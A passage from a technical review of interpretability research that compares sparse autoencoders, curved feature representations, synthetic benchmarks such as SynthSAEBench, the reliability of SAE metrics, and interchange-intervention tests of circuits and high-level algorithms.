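Their theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose some $k$ directions in the dictionary exactly span the $k$-dimensional space containing the shape, the cosine between any two dictionary directions is smaller than $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value (one third for a circle), and the SAE reconstructs the shape well. Then an idealised encoder will reconstruct the shape from those $k$ directions alone, with a comparably small error.

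Unlike an SAE, the idealised encoder can use negative coefficients. The three directions in the hand-worked example have pairwise cosines of −1/2, so the theorem doesn't cover them, even though they reconstruct the circle perfectly. The theorem also assumes that the right directions are already in the dictionary, and doesn't establish whether training puts them there.

To find out what training does, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from known shapes. They made six versions each of eight types, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and straight segments, and placed these 48 shapes at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of points from a few shapes. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 entries on these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 active entries at a time. To measure how well an SAE captured a shape, they picked about as many directions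 as the shape needs and checked how much of the shape those directions rebuilt.

Capture was best with about four active entries. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared the same entries. With many more, redundant entries became active at every point. But four entries can't completely capture a sum of four shapes, which needs ten or eleven coefficients because the planted shapes average about 2.6 dimensions each. This may be why the entries grouped most cleanly with 8 to 16 active. The best setting depends on the measure, and in a real model nobody knows how many shapes are active at once.

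Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 entries each. For concepts such as age, temperature and colour, they added entries one at a time and measured how much of the concept's shape each group could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions each shape needs, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs had some entries that were active for every tenth year, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade. Someone looking at only one kind would have little reason to suspect a helix.

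### A ring or seven spokes?

If a curve is part of how a model works, moving an activation along the curve should change the model's output in an orderly way. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations step by step through their averages for successive temperatures, and the model's most likely description changed smoothly from one temperature word to the next.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of moving an activation from one day of the week to another in the same model. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. When they moved an activation along the curve, probability shifted from each day to the next. When they moved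 it in a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day.

They also compared distances between activations with distances between the model's natural output distributions. For ages, distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with distances between outputs, while straight-line distances had a correlation of 0.36. For weekdays the gap was smaller, with correlations of 0.99 along the curve and 0.89 in a straight line.

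But fitting a smooth closed curve through seven points always produces a ring, whether or not the model uses the positions between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested those positions by moving the weekday activation around the ring at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, before nearly all of the network's computation. The output changed in steps, hardly moving near each day and changing quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother change, probably because that layer is so close to the output.

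They then looked for something the gaps might represent. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a weekday's activation towards the previous day, which suggested the ring might encode the time of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. When they steered the activation halfway to the next day, the model's predicted departure time for a train changed by less than 0.02 hours. Steering by the same distance in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

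Sentences that were uncertain about the day also didn't produce activations between the days' directions. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near one day's direction from the centre but moved inwards. When the two days were equally likely, it was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents the days as seven spokes rather than a continuous ring.

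Seven spokes fit an SAE's explanation language much better than a ring does. One direction for the centre and one for each day describe them well, with each day's coefficient giving how definite that day is. The 18.8% worst-case error of seven directions doesn't matter if the model never uses the points where the error is largest. But the spokes are 44° to 60° apart, so they still don't meet the hypothesis's requirement that directions be nearly perpendicular.

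So weekdays, the field's favourite example of a curved representation, may not form a curve. The same could be true of other fitted shapes, but weekdays have only seven distinct values, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for future work. They also caution that the step-like pattern is limited evidence on its own, because researchers don't fully understand what causes regions of low sensitivity.

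### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE has split a shape across many entries, a researcher might still recover it by finding which entries belong together. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping entries with similar directions, but this method can miss entries that belong to the same shape, because opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions and two directions that span a plane may be perpendicular.

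Bhalla and colleagues use patterns of activity instead. They set $s_i$ to +1 when entry $i$ is active and −1 when it isn't, then fit a formula from physics, called the Ising model, for the logarithm of each pattern's probability:

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} s_i\,J_{ij}\,s_j.$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each entry is active. Each coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how two entries are related after controlling for all the others. Entries that capture a shape together have positive couplings. Entries that shatter a shape are rarely active together, so their couplings are strongly negative. Both signs are therefore evidence that two entries belong to the same shape. Dilution produces a mixture of signs, which makes the groups harder to find.

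In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on the three leading entries for each of three concepts. Couplings and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the concepts best, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. The test covered only nine entries, however, and Engels and colleagues did find circles using similarity of direction. When Bhalla and colleagues ran the full procedure without labels, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group they hadn't looked for, which tracked the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

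But they call this kind of recovery an unreliable workaround. Many entries respond to more than one concept, which blurs the pattern, and a grouping can't be better than the tiling it is built from.

### Do curves explain the failures of SAEs?

Bhalla and colleagues trace three of the problems researchers have had with SAEs to curved representations. SAEs trained on the same model learn different entries, steering with a single entry often works badly, and individual entries can be hard to describe.

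The circle shows how this could happen. Rotating the three directions by any angle gives another dictionary that rebuilds every point exactly, so training could produce any of infinitely many equally good dictionaries. Steering fails because moving in a straight line leaves the circle. If Monday and Tuesday are neighbours among seven evenly spaced points, adding one unit of Tuesday's direction to Monday's point gives a point halfway between the two days in angle, but 80% farther from the centre than either.

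The instability is large. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For an SAE with about 131,000 entries on one component of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries had a close match in a second SAE. They suggested that different runs might break up nonlinear features differently. Bhalla and colleagues found some support for this idea. Individual entries matched poorly across SAEs, but the SAEs gave similar positions along a particular shape.

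Curved representations can't be the only cause of this instability, because the type of SAE also matters. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a penalty on coefficients were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

SAEs can also fail when every feature is a straight line. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three directions 120° apart. Here each direction is a real, separate concept, and the concepts have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Because the directions partly cancel, the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0, missing two of the three concepts.

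No method can recover the strengths in this case, because three directions 120° apart add up to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activation as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Cui and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when concepts are so rare that two are almost never present together, and that otherwise SAEs don't generally recover the true features. Their proofs use a simplified SAE whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder, with no bias terms or sparsity penalty, so the results may not carry over in full to the SAEs used in practice. Cui and colleagues suggest giving less weight to the dimensions of the activation that mix the most concepts.

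In both cases the SAE could return the same three directions, but the coefficients would vary differently. On a circle of radius 1, two active coefficients $a$ and $b$ must satisfy $a^2 + b^2 - ab = 1$, while separate concepts can have any strengths. A list of directions doesn't show this difference, so a researcher has to examine the coefficients together.

Tests on artificial activations built from straight feature directions can also make SAEs seem more reliable than they are on real text. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) built artificial activations from known directions. When two features were present together, sufficiently wide SAEs activated roughly the entries that each feature had activated alone. On real text, adding an adjective before a noun switched off some of the noun's entries, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. The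 experiment doesn't establish whether curves, overlapping directions or something else caused the loss.

An SAE's poor performance alone is therefore not evidence that a model's representations are curved. Bhalla and colleagues' account is most convincing where they show the shape separately, as they do for years and colours.

### Larger languages

The most direct remedy is to let each concept have several dimensions. Engels and colleagues proposed a revised hypothesis in 2024, in which an activation is a sum of a few low-dimensional features instead of single directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a method that groups dictionary directions into blocks. The encoder gives each block a few coordinates, which may be negative, and two of the three versions keep only the blocks whose coordinates have the largest overall magnitude. One block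 of two directions can reconstruct an entire circle.

They tested the method on planted sums of lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. Each score is the share of a shape's variance that its best-matching block explains, and the highest attainable score was about 0.99.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Three block methods | 0.93–0.97 |
| SMixAE, another multidimensional method | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
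| MFA, which picks one subspace per activation | 0.38 |

Fel and colleagues' test matches their method, since they derived the method from the additive mixture of manifolds and generated the data from the same mixture. An ordinary SAE also had little chance of doing well under this scoring, because each of its blocks has one direction, and a single direction can explain at most half the variance of points spread evenly around a circle. MFA failed because it treats each activation as coming from a single subspace, but the planted activations were sums. When Fel and colleagues changed MFA to sum contributions from the subspaces, its score rose to 0.88.

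Their results on a real network are better evidence, because they did not build in the structure they were looking for. They compared methods by the number of bits needed to describe an activation of DINOv3, a vision model, to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label stands for several directions. For example, if each block has three directions, choosing 2 blocks out of 100 takes about 12 bits, while choosing the same 6 directions individually out of 300 takes about 40. Larger blocks also need more coordinates, which limits the saving. Descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Even when blocks could have 16 dimensions, they used about three on average.

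Fel and colleagues also studied InceptionV1, an older image model with well-known neurons that detect curves at particular angles. Each neuron, and each entry in an ordinary SAE, covers a narrow range of angles, while a single block covered the full range.

Fel and colleagues, in their 2025 study of the vision model DINOv2, suggest another possibility, that an activation is a sum of several averages, each taken over a few typical examples. They base this on how transformers work: each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the network adds the heads' outputs. An image patch might be partly rabbit among the animals, mostly brown among the colours and fairly fluffy among the textures. They call this the Minkowski representation hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one shape to every point of another.

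The separate averages matter because a single average over all examples can't separate the factors, as Bhalla and colleagues prove for a related method. With a single average, each example has to stand for a whole combination, such as a brown rabbit, so ten animals and ten colours would need 100 examples instead of 20.

The evidence for the Minkowski hypothesis is indirect. Fel and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,000 entries on DINOv2 and found that its directions overlapped more than the linear hypothesis predicts. They also found that the activations within an image formed smooth, connected sets, even after the researchers removed positional information. Both findings fit the Minkowski hypothesis, but they would also fit other kinds of curved or grouped representation.

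Some researchers keep a single direction for each concept and add structure between the directions. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones so that general concepts can sit above specific ones. In *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, Brill (2024) gives theoretical support for such hierarchies by modelling natural data as clusters that contain smaller clusters and inferring that features should form something like a tree. But Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama, including Matryoshka SAEs, and the results across the five pointed to dilution. Temporal SAEs use word order, which helps them find features that persist over a passage.

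A block of feature directions can't express everything about a shape. For example, a block of two directions specifies a plane, but it can rebuild a ring, a filled disc or seven spokes in that plane equally well. To find out which one the model uses, a researcher has to look at where the activations fall within the plane and test whether the points between them affect the output.

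## Tests of sparse autoencoders with planted features

SynthSAEBench tests SAEs on artificial activations instead of a language model's. Every activation is a sum of linear features, so the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction, and curved features can't cause a poor score.

### How the benchmark makes an activation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions and adjusted them slightly to reduce their overlap. The cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour still averages about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google.

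To make an activation, the program first selects the active features. It draws a random number for each feature from a bell curve and activates the feature if the number exceeds its threshold. The thresholds make the most common features active about 40% of the time and the rarest about 0.05% of the time. The random numbers are weakly correlated, so some features tend to appear together.

The program then enforces a hierarchy on 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of any parent can be active at a time. For example, a "dog" feature could be active only when "animal" is active and "bird" is not.

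Finally, each active feature gets a strength, typically around 4 or 5, with a child's strength scaled by its parent's. The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, weighted by their strengths, plus a small constant vector. About 34 of the 16,384 features are active on average.

### Matching entries to features

The main recovery score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs SAE entries with planted features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine, ignoring signs. With $L$ entries, $N$ features and all directions scaled to length 1,

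$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{\text{pairs } (i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|,$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of entry $j$ and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$.

Under the one-to-one rule, two entries can't both get credit for matching the same feature. Suppose one entry has a cosine of 0.9 with "dog" and 0.4 with "cat", and another has 0.8 with "dog" and 0.1 with "cat". If both could count as "dog", the average would be 0.85. Since only one can, the best pairing matches the first entry with "cat" and the second with "dog", for an average of 0.6.

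A second score, F1, measures how well each entry detects the planted feature closest to it in direction. It combines precision (how often the feature is active when the entry is) with recall (how often the entry is active when the feature is). The score is averaged over entries, so planted features that no entry represents do not lower the SAE's score.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 entries each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88, and the best MCC, which was 0.78 according to a follow-up post, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026). A cosine of 0.78 corresponds to an angle of about 39°, so a typical entry points well away from its feature. Logistic-regression probes, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features, reached an average F1 of 0.974. The activations therefore contained the information needed to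 detect those features, but the SAEs failed to extract all of it.

Matching Pursuit SAEs rebuilt the activations best but recovered the features poorly. They encode an activation by choosing the direction that best fits it, subtracting that direction's contribution, and repeating with the remainder, so they need no separate encoder. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the planted directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. This is probably because a more flexible encoding method can use accidental overlaps to rebuild an activation from the wrong features.

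### When a wrong dictionary reconstructs better

The SAEs had 4,096 entries, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because an SAE for a language model probably has fewer entries than the model has features. An SAE whose entries matched any 4,096 of the true directions would still get a perfect MCC, because the formula divides by the number of entries or features, whichever is smaller. But SAEs are trained to reduce reconstruction error, and when Chanin trained a dictionary of this size with a perfect encoder, its MCC reached only about 0.87.

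Reconstruction can favour the wrong directions. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Half of the activations contain "animal" alone and half contain both. The SAE's dictionary has two entries, but the SAE can use only one at a time. If the entries are the true directions, the SAE rebuilds the first kind of activation perfectly and has a squared error of 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. If we replace "dog" with a direction halfway between "animal" and "dog", the average error is zero, but the dictionary no longer contains "dog".

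*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) measured this effect with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE built from the true directions but limited to an average of five active entries had a squared error of 4.88. A trained SAE with the same limit mixed correlated features and had a squared error of 2.73. The paper also proves that when the limit is too low, training moves an SAE away from the true directions even if it starts with them.

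In these cases, the language can express the correct explanation, but a wrong dictionary has lower reconstruction error, so a better search for low error would only find the wrong one more reliably.

### Two conclusions from the same scores

The first of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's two conclusions is that an SAE architecture that fails when the linear representation hypothesis holds is unlikely to work on real models. This conclusion is sound because the test favours SAEs, which rely on that hypothesis, by using data built to satisfy it.

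The argument applies only to methods that assume straight directions, so a method built for curves could fail this test and still be useful. The planted data could also be harder than a real network in other ways, since nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. But the benchmark reproduces several patterns from real models, including the good recovery and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs and the gap between SAEs and probes.

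In their second conclusion, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso disagree with people who blame SAE failures on the linear representation hypothesis. They write that the bottleneck lies in SAE architectures and their training, "not in the representation hypothesis". Their data support only half of this claim. SAEs fail even on straight features, so at least one bottleneck isn't caused by curved features. But every activation in the benchmark obeys the hypothesis, so the experiment can't show how much worse SAEs would do if the hypothesis were false.

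Reproducing the patterns seen in real models also doesn't show what causes them there. SAEs might do worse than probes on a real model because of feature overlap and hierarchy, as they do here, because they split curves into pieces, or for both reasons. The circles and spheres that Bhalla and colleagues planted also caused SAEs to fail.

If the architecture were the only bottleneck, an SAE that overcame it on planted data should also do better on language models. Chanin had Anthropic's model Claude try to improve the benchmark scores, and occasionally made suggestions. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One of the changes computes the coefficients, then corrects them using what the reconstruction missed. At the setting that worked best on the benchmark, this change seemed to break SAEs on language models, and the evidence on the other changes was too noisy to be decisive.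 Chanin suspects that many of the high scores come from over-optimising for one synthetic model, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a second bottleneck remains.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, had more success with a related idea, that overlapping directions compete to explain an activation. Rain and a sprinkler compete in the same way to explain wet grass. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less so. Vafaii and colleagues prove that an encoder that computes each coefficient from a single weighted sum of the activation generally can't get the probabilities of competing explanations right. Their method, BeFOND, updates the coefficients repeatedly so that overlapping directions can suppress one another.

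BeFOND beat the other tested SAEs on a version of SynthSAEBench with one entry per planted feature. It also did well on Gemma-2-2B, including on RAVEL, which tests whether a researcher can edit one attribute of something, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak. With 524,288 entries, BeFOND scored 0.827 on RAVEL, against 0.748 for BatchTopK, the best standard SAE trained on the same amount of text.

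BeFOND still represents activations as sums of directions, so its gain is good evidence that the algorithm was limiting the performance of SAEs on a real model. We don't know how much of the remaining error comes from curved features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that linear directions may not suit every concept and that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to model. They hope to add curved features and the sums of averages that Fel and colleagues proposed, though they expect scoring SAEs on curves to be hard. They also suggest building synthetic models on different hypotheses and comparing how SAEs train on each with how they train on real activations, which would bear directly on their second conclusion.

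### SAEs with frozen parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on planted features that had no correlations or hierarchy. They combined 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 entries and the correct average number of active entries. Too few entries or too low a limit on active entries therefore can't explain a failure.

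When all the features were equally common, three of the four architectures explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. Unlike TopK, BatchTopK limits only the average number of active entries across a batch, and just three of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any of its entries. When some features were much rarer than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

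Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four architectures on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again did best and Matryoshka did worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had tested five architectures on the same planted data and found that Matryoshka did best. The two papers used different training procedures and recovery scores, so a ranking on this benchmark doesn't establish a general ranking of architectures.

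On real activations, whose true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that were prevented from learning fully. One version kept its dictionary directions fixed at random values. Another let each direction move only while its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or higher. A third kept the encoder's weights random. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs. The probing column shows how accurately a single entry can identify a concept; guessing would score 0.5.

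| Version | Explained variance | Probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions nearly fixed | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

They also had a language model describe what activates each entry, then tested whether another copy could use the description to predict when the entry would be active. SAEs with nearly fixed directions scored 0.88, and fully trained ones 0.90.

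Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that these metrics therefore can't be used to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The table supports a weaker version of this conclusion, because no single baseline matches the trained SAE in every column. Across the models and layers they tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for RAVEL.

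The baselines can also learn more than one would expect from their names. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, which is far more than chance in 2,304 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine to 0.95, the maximum cosine with such a feature fell to about 0.31. The RAVEL score fell only to 0.681, while explained variance fell to 0.691. A high RAVEL score is therefore weak evidence that the directions are accurate, though the encoder could still learn.

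TopK's advantage on planted data did not appear on Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK recovered the planted features well only because the data was simplified. They may be right, but their evidence comes from metrics that, by their own argument, don't show whether an SAE has recovered features.

They recommend training the same baselines alongside any new SAE and comparing their scores on each metric. This takes less work than finding the true features, and a large gap would at least show that a mostly random dictionary doesn't do just as well.

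### Testing the metrics

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used planted features to check the metrics themselves. The metrics came from SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs on language models. Three of them have versions that work on artificial activations:

- Sparse probing measures how well a few entries can identify a concept.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male. It deletes the entries most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
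- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the entries that matter most to one classifier and checks that related classifiers suffer less.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared their ranking on each metric with their ranking by MCC. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Each metric has a setting for how many entries to use or delete.

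| Metric | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4 or 16 entries) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features (1, 4 or 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 deleted) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 deleted) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked recovery fairly well, but its scores saturate easily. With 16 entries, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

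Chanin also built a perfect SAE, or oracle, from 4,096 of the true directions and their exact strengths. At SCR's standard setting of ten deletions, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the oracle. One plausible reason is that the oracle stores a single unwanted feature in one entry, so the other nine deletions can remove information the classifier needs.

To see which parts of an SAE affect each metric, Chanin made two damaged versions of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One kept the encoder but shuffled the dictionary directions among the entries, so every entry had the wrong direction. The other had random weights throughout and about the same number of active entries.

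| Metric | Original | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (5 entries) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR (10 deleted) | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP (10 deleted) | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing and automatic descriptions depend only on when entries are active, so they can't detect that every direction is wrong. Among the frozen baselines, an SAE with fixed random directions can still do well at probing because its encoder has learned, so only the baseline with a fixed encoder tests the probing metric.

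RAVEL does detect the shuffling. The shuffled SAE scores far below the 0.554 that Korznikov and colleagues got with fixed random directions, probably because their encoder could adapt to those directions during training. The comparison is rough because the SAEs differ. RAVEL needs a real language model to edit, so Chanin couldn't check its rankings against planted features.

SCR and TPP also detect the shuffling, but Chanin advises against using either. Both agree poorly with MCC, and when the test deleted many entries, their scores tended to fall over the course of training for SAEs on Gemma. The most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, though it still separated similar SAEs poorly.

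### Validated on straight features

The features in SynthSAEBench are all straight directions, so a metric that agrees with MCC there gives higher scores to SAEs that find straight directions. If a metric scores a worse SAE above the oracle, it has failed under favourable conditions, which is a good reason to distrust it. Passing is much weaker evidence about whether the metric works for curved features.

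A sparse probing task might be to detect whether a sentence is about Tuesday. An SAE with one entry per day of the week would do very well whether the model represents the days as seven separate directions or uses every position around a continuous ring. The score would correctly measure how well the entries detect days, but we couldn't tell from it which structure the model uses.

MCC couldn't settle this either, because it compares the dictionary with a list of true directions. A continuous ring has no such list, since many rotated sets of directions reconstruct it equally well.

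Even when every planted feature is a straight direction, a metric's reliability can depend on other details of the planted data. Chanin trained five SAEs on each of three variants of the benchmark. At the standard setting, SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.90 in the variant where feature strengths varied more widely, but −0.10 in the variant where features were active 1.5 times as often. All features were straight in both variants, though five SAEs are too few to estimate the correlations precisely.

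## Circuits and high-level algorithms

A dictionary of feature directions describes what an activation contains, but not the steps by which the network turns one activation into the next. Researchers describe those steps in two main ways. One is a circuit, which they test by ablation, switching off everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains. The other is a high-level algorithm, a short procedure with named variables, such as "do the first two inputs match?". Testing it requires a map from each variable to some part of the network's activations.

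Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe two approaches that work in opposite orders. One first finds the circuit where the computation happens and then interprets its parts. The other starts with an algorithm the network might compute and then searches for where the network computes it.

"Switching off" a component can mean replacing its value with zero, with its average value, or with its value on some other input. Suppose a component adds 5 to the output on every input. Replacing its value with zero lowers the output by 5, so the component seems to matter. The other two replacements change nothing. A circuit that leaves this component out would therefore fail a test that uses zero but pass tests that use the other two replacements.

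### An interchange test by hand

An interchange intervention replaces an internal value with the one it takes on another input. Take a small network that receives four bits and outputs 1 if both pairs match or neither does. It has two hidden units,

$$h_1 = |x_1 - x_2|, \qquad h_2 = |x_3 - x_4|,$$

and outputs 1 when $h_1 = h_2$. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ stores the answer to "do $x_1$ and $x_2$ match?", with 0 for yes and 1 for no.

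On the base input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so $h_1 = 0$, $h_2 = 1$ and the output is 0. On the source input 0, 1, 0, 0, $h_1 = 1$. If we run the network on the base input but force $h_1$ to its source value of 1, the two units are equal and the output becomes 1. The same swap in the algorithm changes the first answer from yes to no. Both answers are then no, so the algorithm also outputs 1.

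A rival hypothesis is that $h_1$ stores $x_1$ and the network compares it with $x_2$ later. This time we take 0, 0, 1, 1 as the source. Here $h_1$ is 0, as it was on the base input, so the swap changes nothing and the network still outputs 0. The rival hypothesis wrongly predicts an output of 1, because replacing $x_1$ with 0 while keeping the base input's $x_2 = 1$ leaves no match in either pair.

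Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. The correct hypothesis scores 100% over all 256 pairs of base and source inputs. The rival scores 50%, because it agrees with the network only when $x_2$ is the same in both inputs. We couldn't have told the two algorithms apart without swaps, since both give the right output on all 16 inputs.

### When the language is too poor

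A circuit is made of whole components, but the network may spread a variable across several of them. Suppose two units hold $h_1 = p + q$ and $h_2 = p - q$. Swapping either unit changes both $p$ and $q$, so a method that can only swap whole units cannot isolate $p$. A method that can swap combinations of units can, because $(h_1 + h_2)/2 = p$.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, measured this effect on a larger version of the matching task. Each of the four inputs was a list of four numbers, and the network had three hidden layers of 16 units. They used distributed alignment search, which fixes an algorithm and trains a map so that the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. Maps that could only pick out whole units generally did worst. Linear maps, which can rotate the activations first, did much better in the early layers, but their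 accuracy dropped substantially in the third. Nonlinear maps came close to 100% in every layer. A nonlinear map can score highly for other reasons, so this result doesn't establish that the third layer stores the answers nonlinearly.

Redundant paths cause a different problem. In the earlier toy network with two copies of the input, removing either copy alone changes no ordinary output. Someone who tests each copy separately will conclude that neither matters. A search that permanently removes each component it finds unnecessary will keep whichever copy it tests last. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that real networks also have other pathways that compensate when researchers remove a part, which is called the hydra effect.

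Replacement models address the problem of grain by changing the components. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* discusses an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They traced the answer with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the original using parts people can read. In the resulting graph, a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature in the original model and put a "California" feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento".

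This is good evidence that something like Texas is an intermediate step. But the features belong to the transcoder, and the original model may not divide its computation in the same way. Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so a close imitation doesn't prove that the mechanism is shared. The swap is a stronger test because the original model produced the answer "Sacramento."

A transcoder never imitates the original component perfectly. Researchers can add the difference on a particular input as an error term. If the original component contributes 10 and the readable features contribute 8, an error term of 2 makes the total exact, but the explanation doesn't explain that 2. The term is also specific to that input. On another input, the original might contribute 4 and the features 7, and adding the old error term would give 9 instead of 4. A large error term means that the explanation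 is incomplete, but the cause may be either a transcoder that needs more training or a computation that the features cannot express.

### When the language is too rich

If swapping whole units is too restrictive, researchers can allow more general maps, but a map that is general enough can make a false algorithm fit.

A network can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1, by copying the bits into hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ and outputting 1 if they differ by more than 0.5. Someone might claim that this network first computes a variable $V$, which is 1 when both inputs are 1, and then outputs 1 if $V$ is 0 and at least one input is 1. The claimed algorithm gives the right answers, but the network doesn't use it.

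To test the claim, we need a map that turns $(h_1, h_2)$ into two new coordinates, one for $V$ and one for everything else, and can also turn them back. Let the second coordinate simply record which of the four inputs the network received. There are eight combinations:

| $V$ | Rest taken from input | Output the algorithm requires | State the map assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 0 | (0, 0) |
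| 0 | 01 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 11 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 00 | 0 | (5, 5) |
| 1 | 01 | 0 | (6, 6) |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | (7, 7) |
| 0 | 11 | 1 | (0, 5) |

The first four combinations occur when the network runs normally, so the map has to return them to their actual states. The last four arise only from swaps, so the map can send them to any unused states. We chose states that produce the output the false algorithm predicts, so the false algorithm now scores 100%.

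A rotation can't do this. It splits each state into two perpendicular parts, one of which stands for $V$. One swap combines the $V$ part from input 11 with the other part from 00, and a second swap does the reverse. The state for 00 is zero, so the two results are the two parts of (1, 1). They add up to (1, 1), where the units are equal, so the gap between the units in one part is the negative of the gap in the other. The network therefore gives the same output for both swaps, but the algorithm requires 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

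Sutter and colleagues prove that the trick in the table works in general. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
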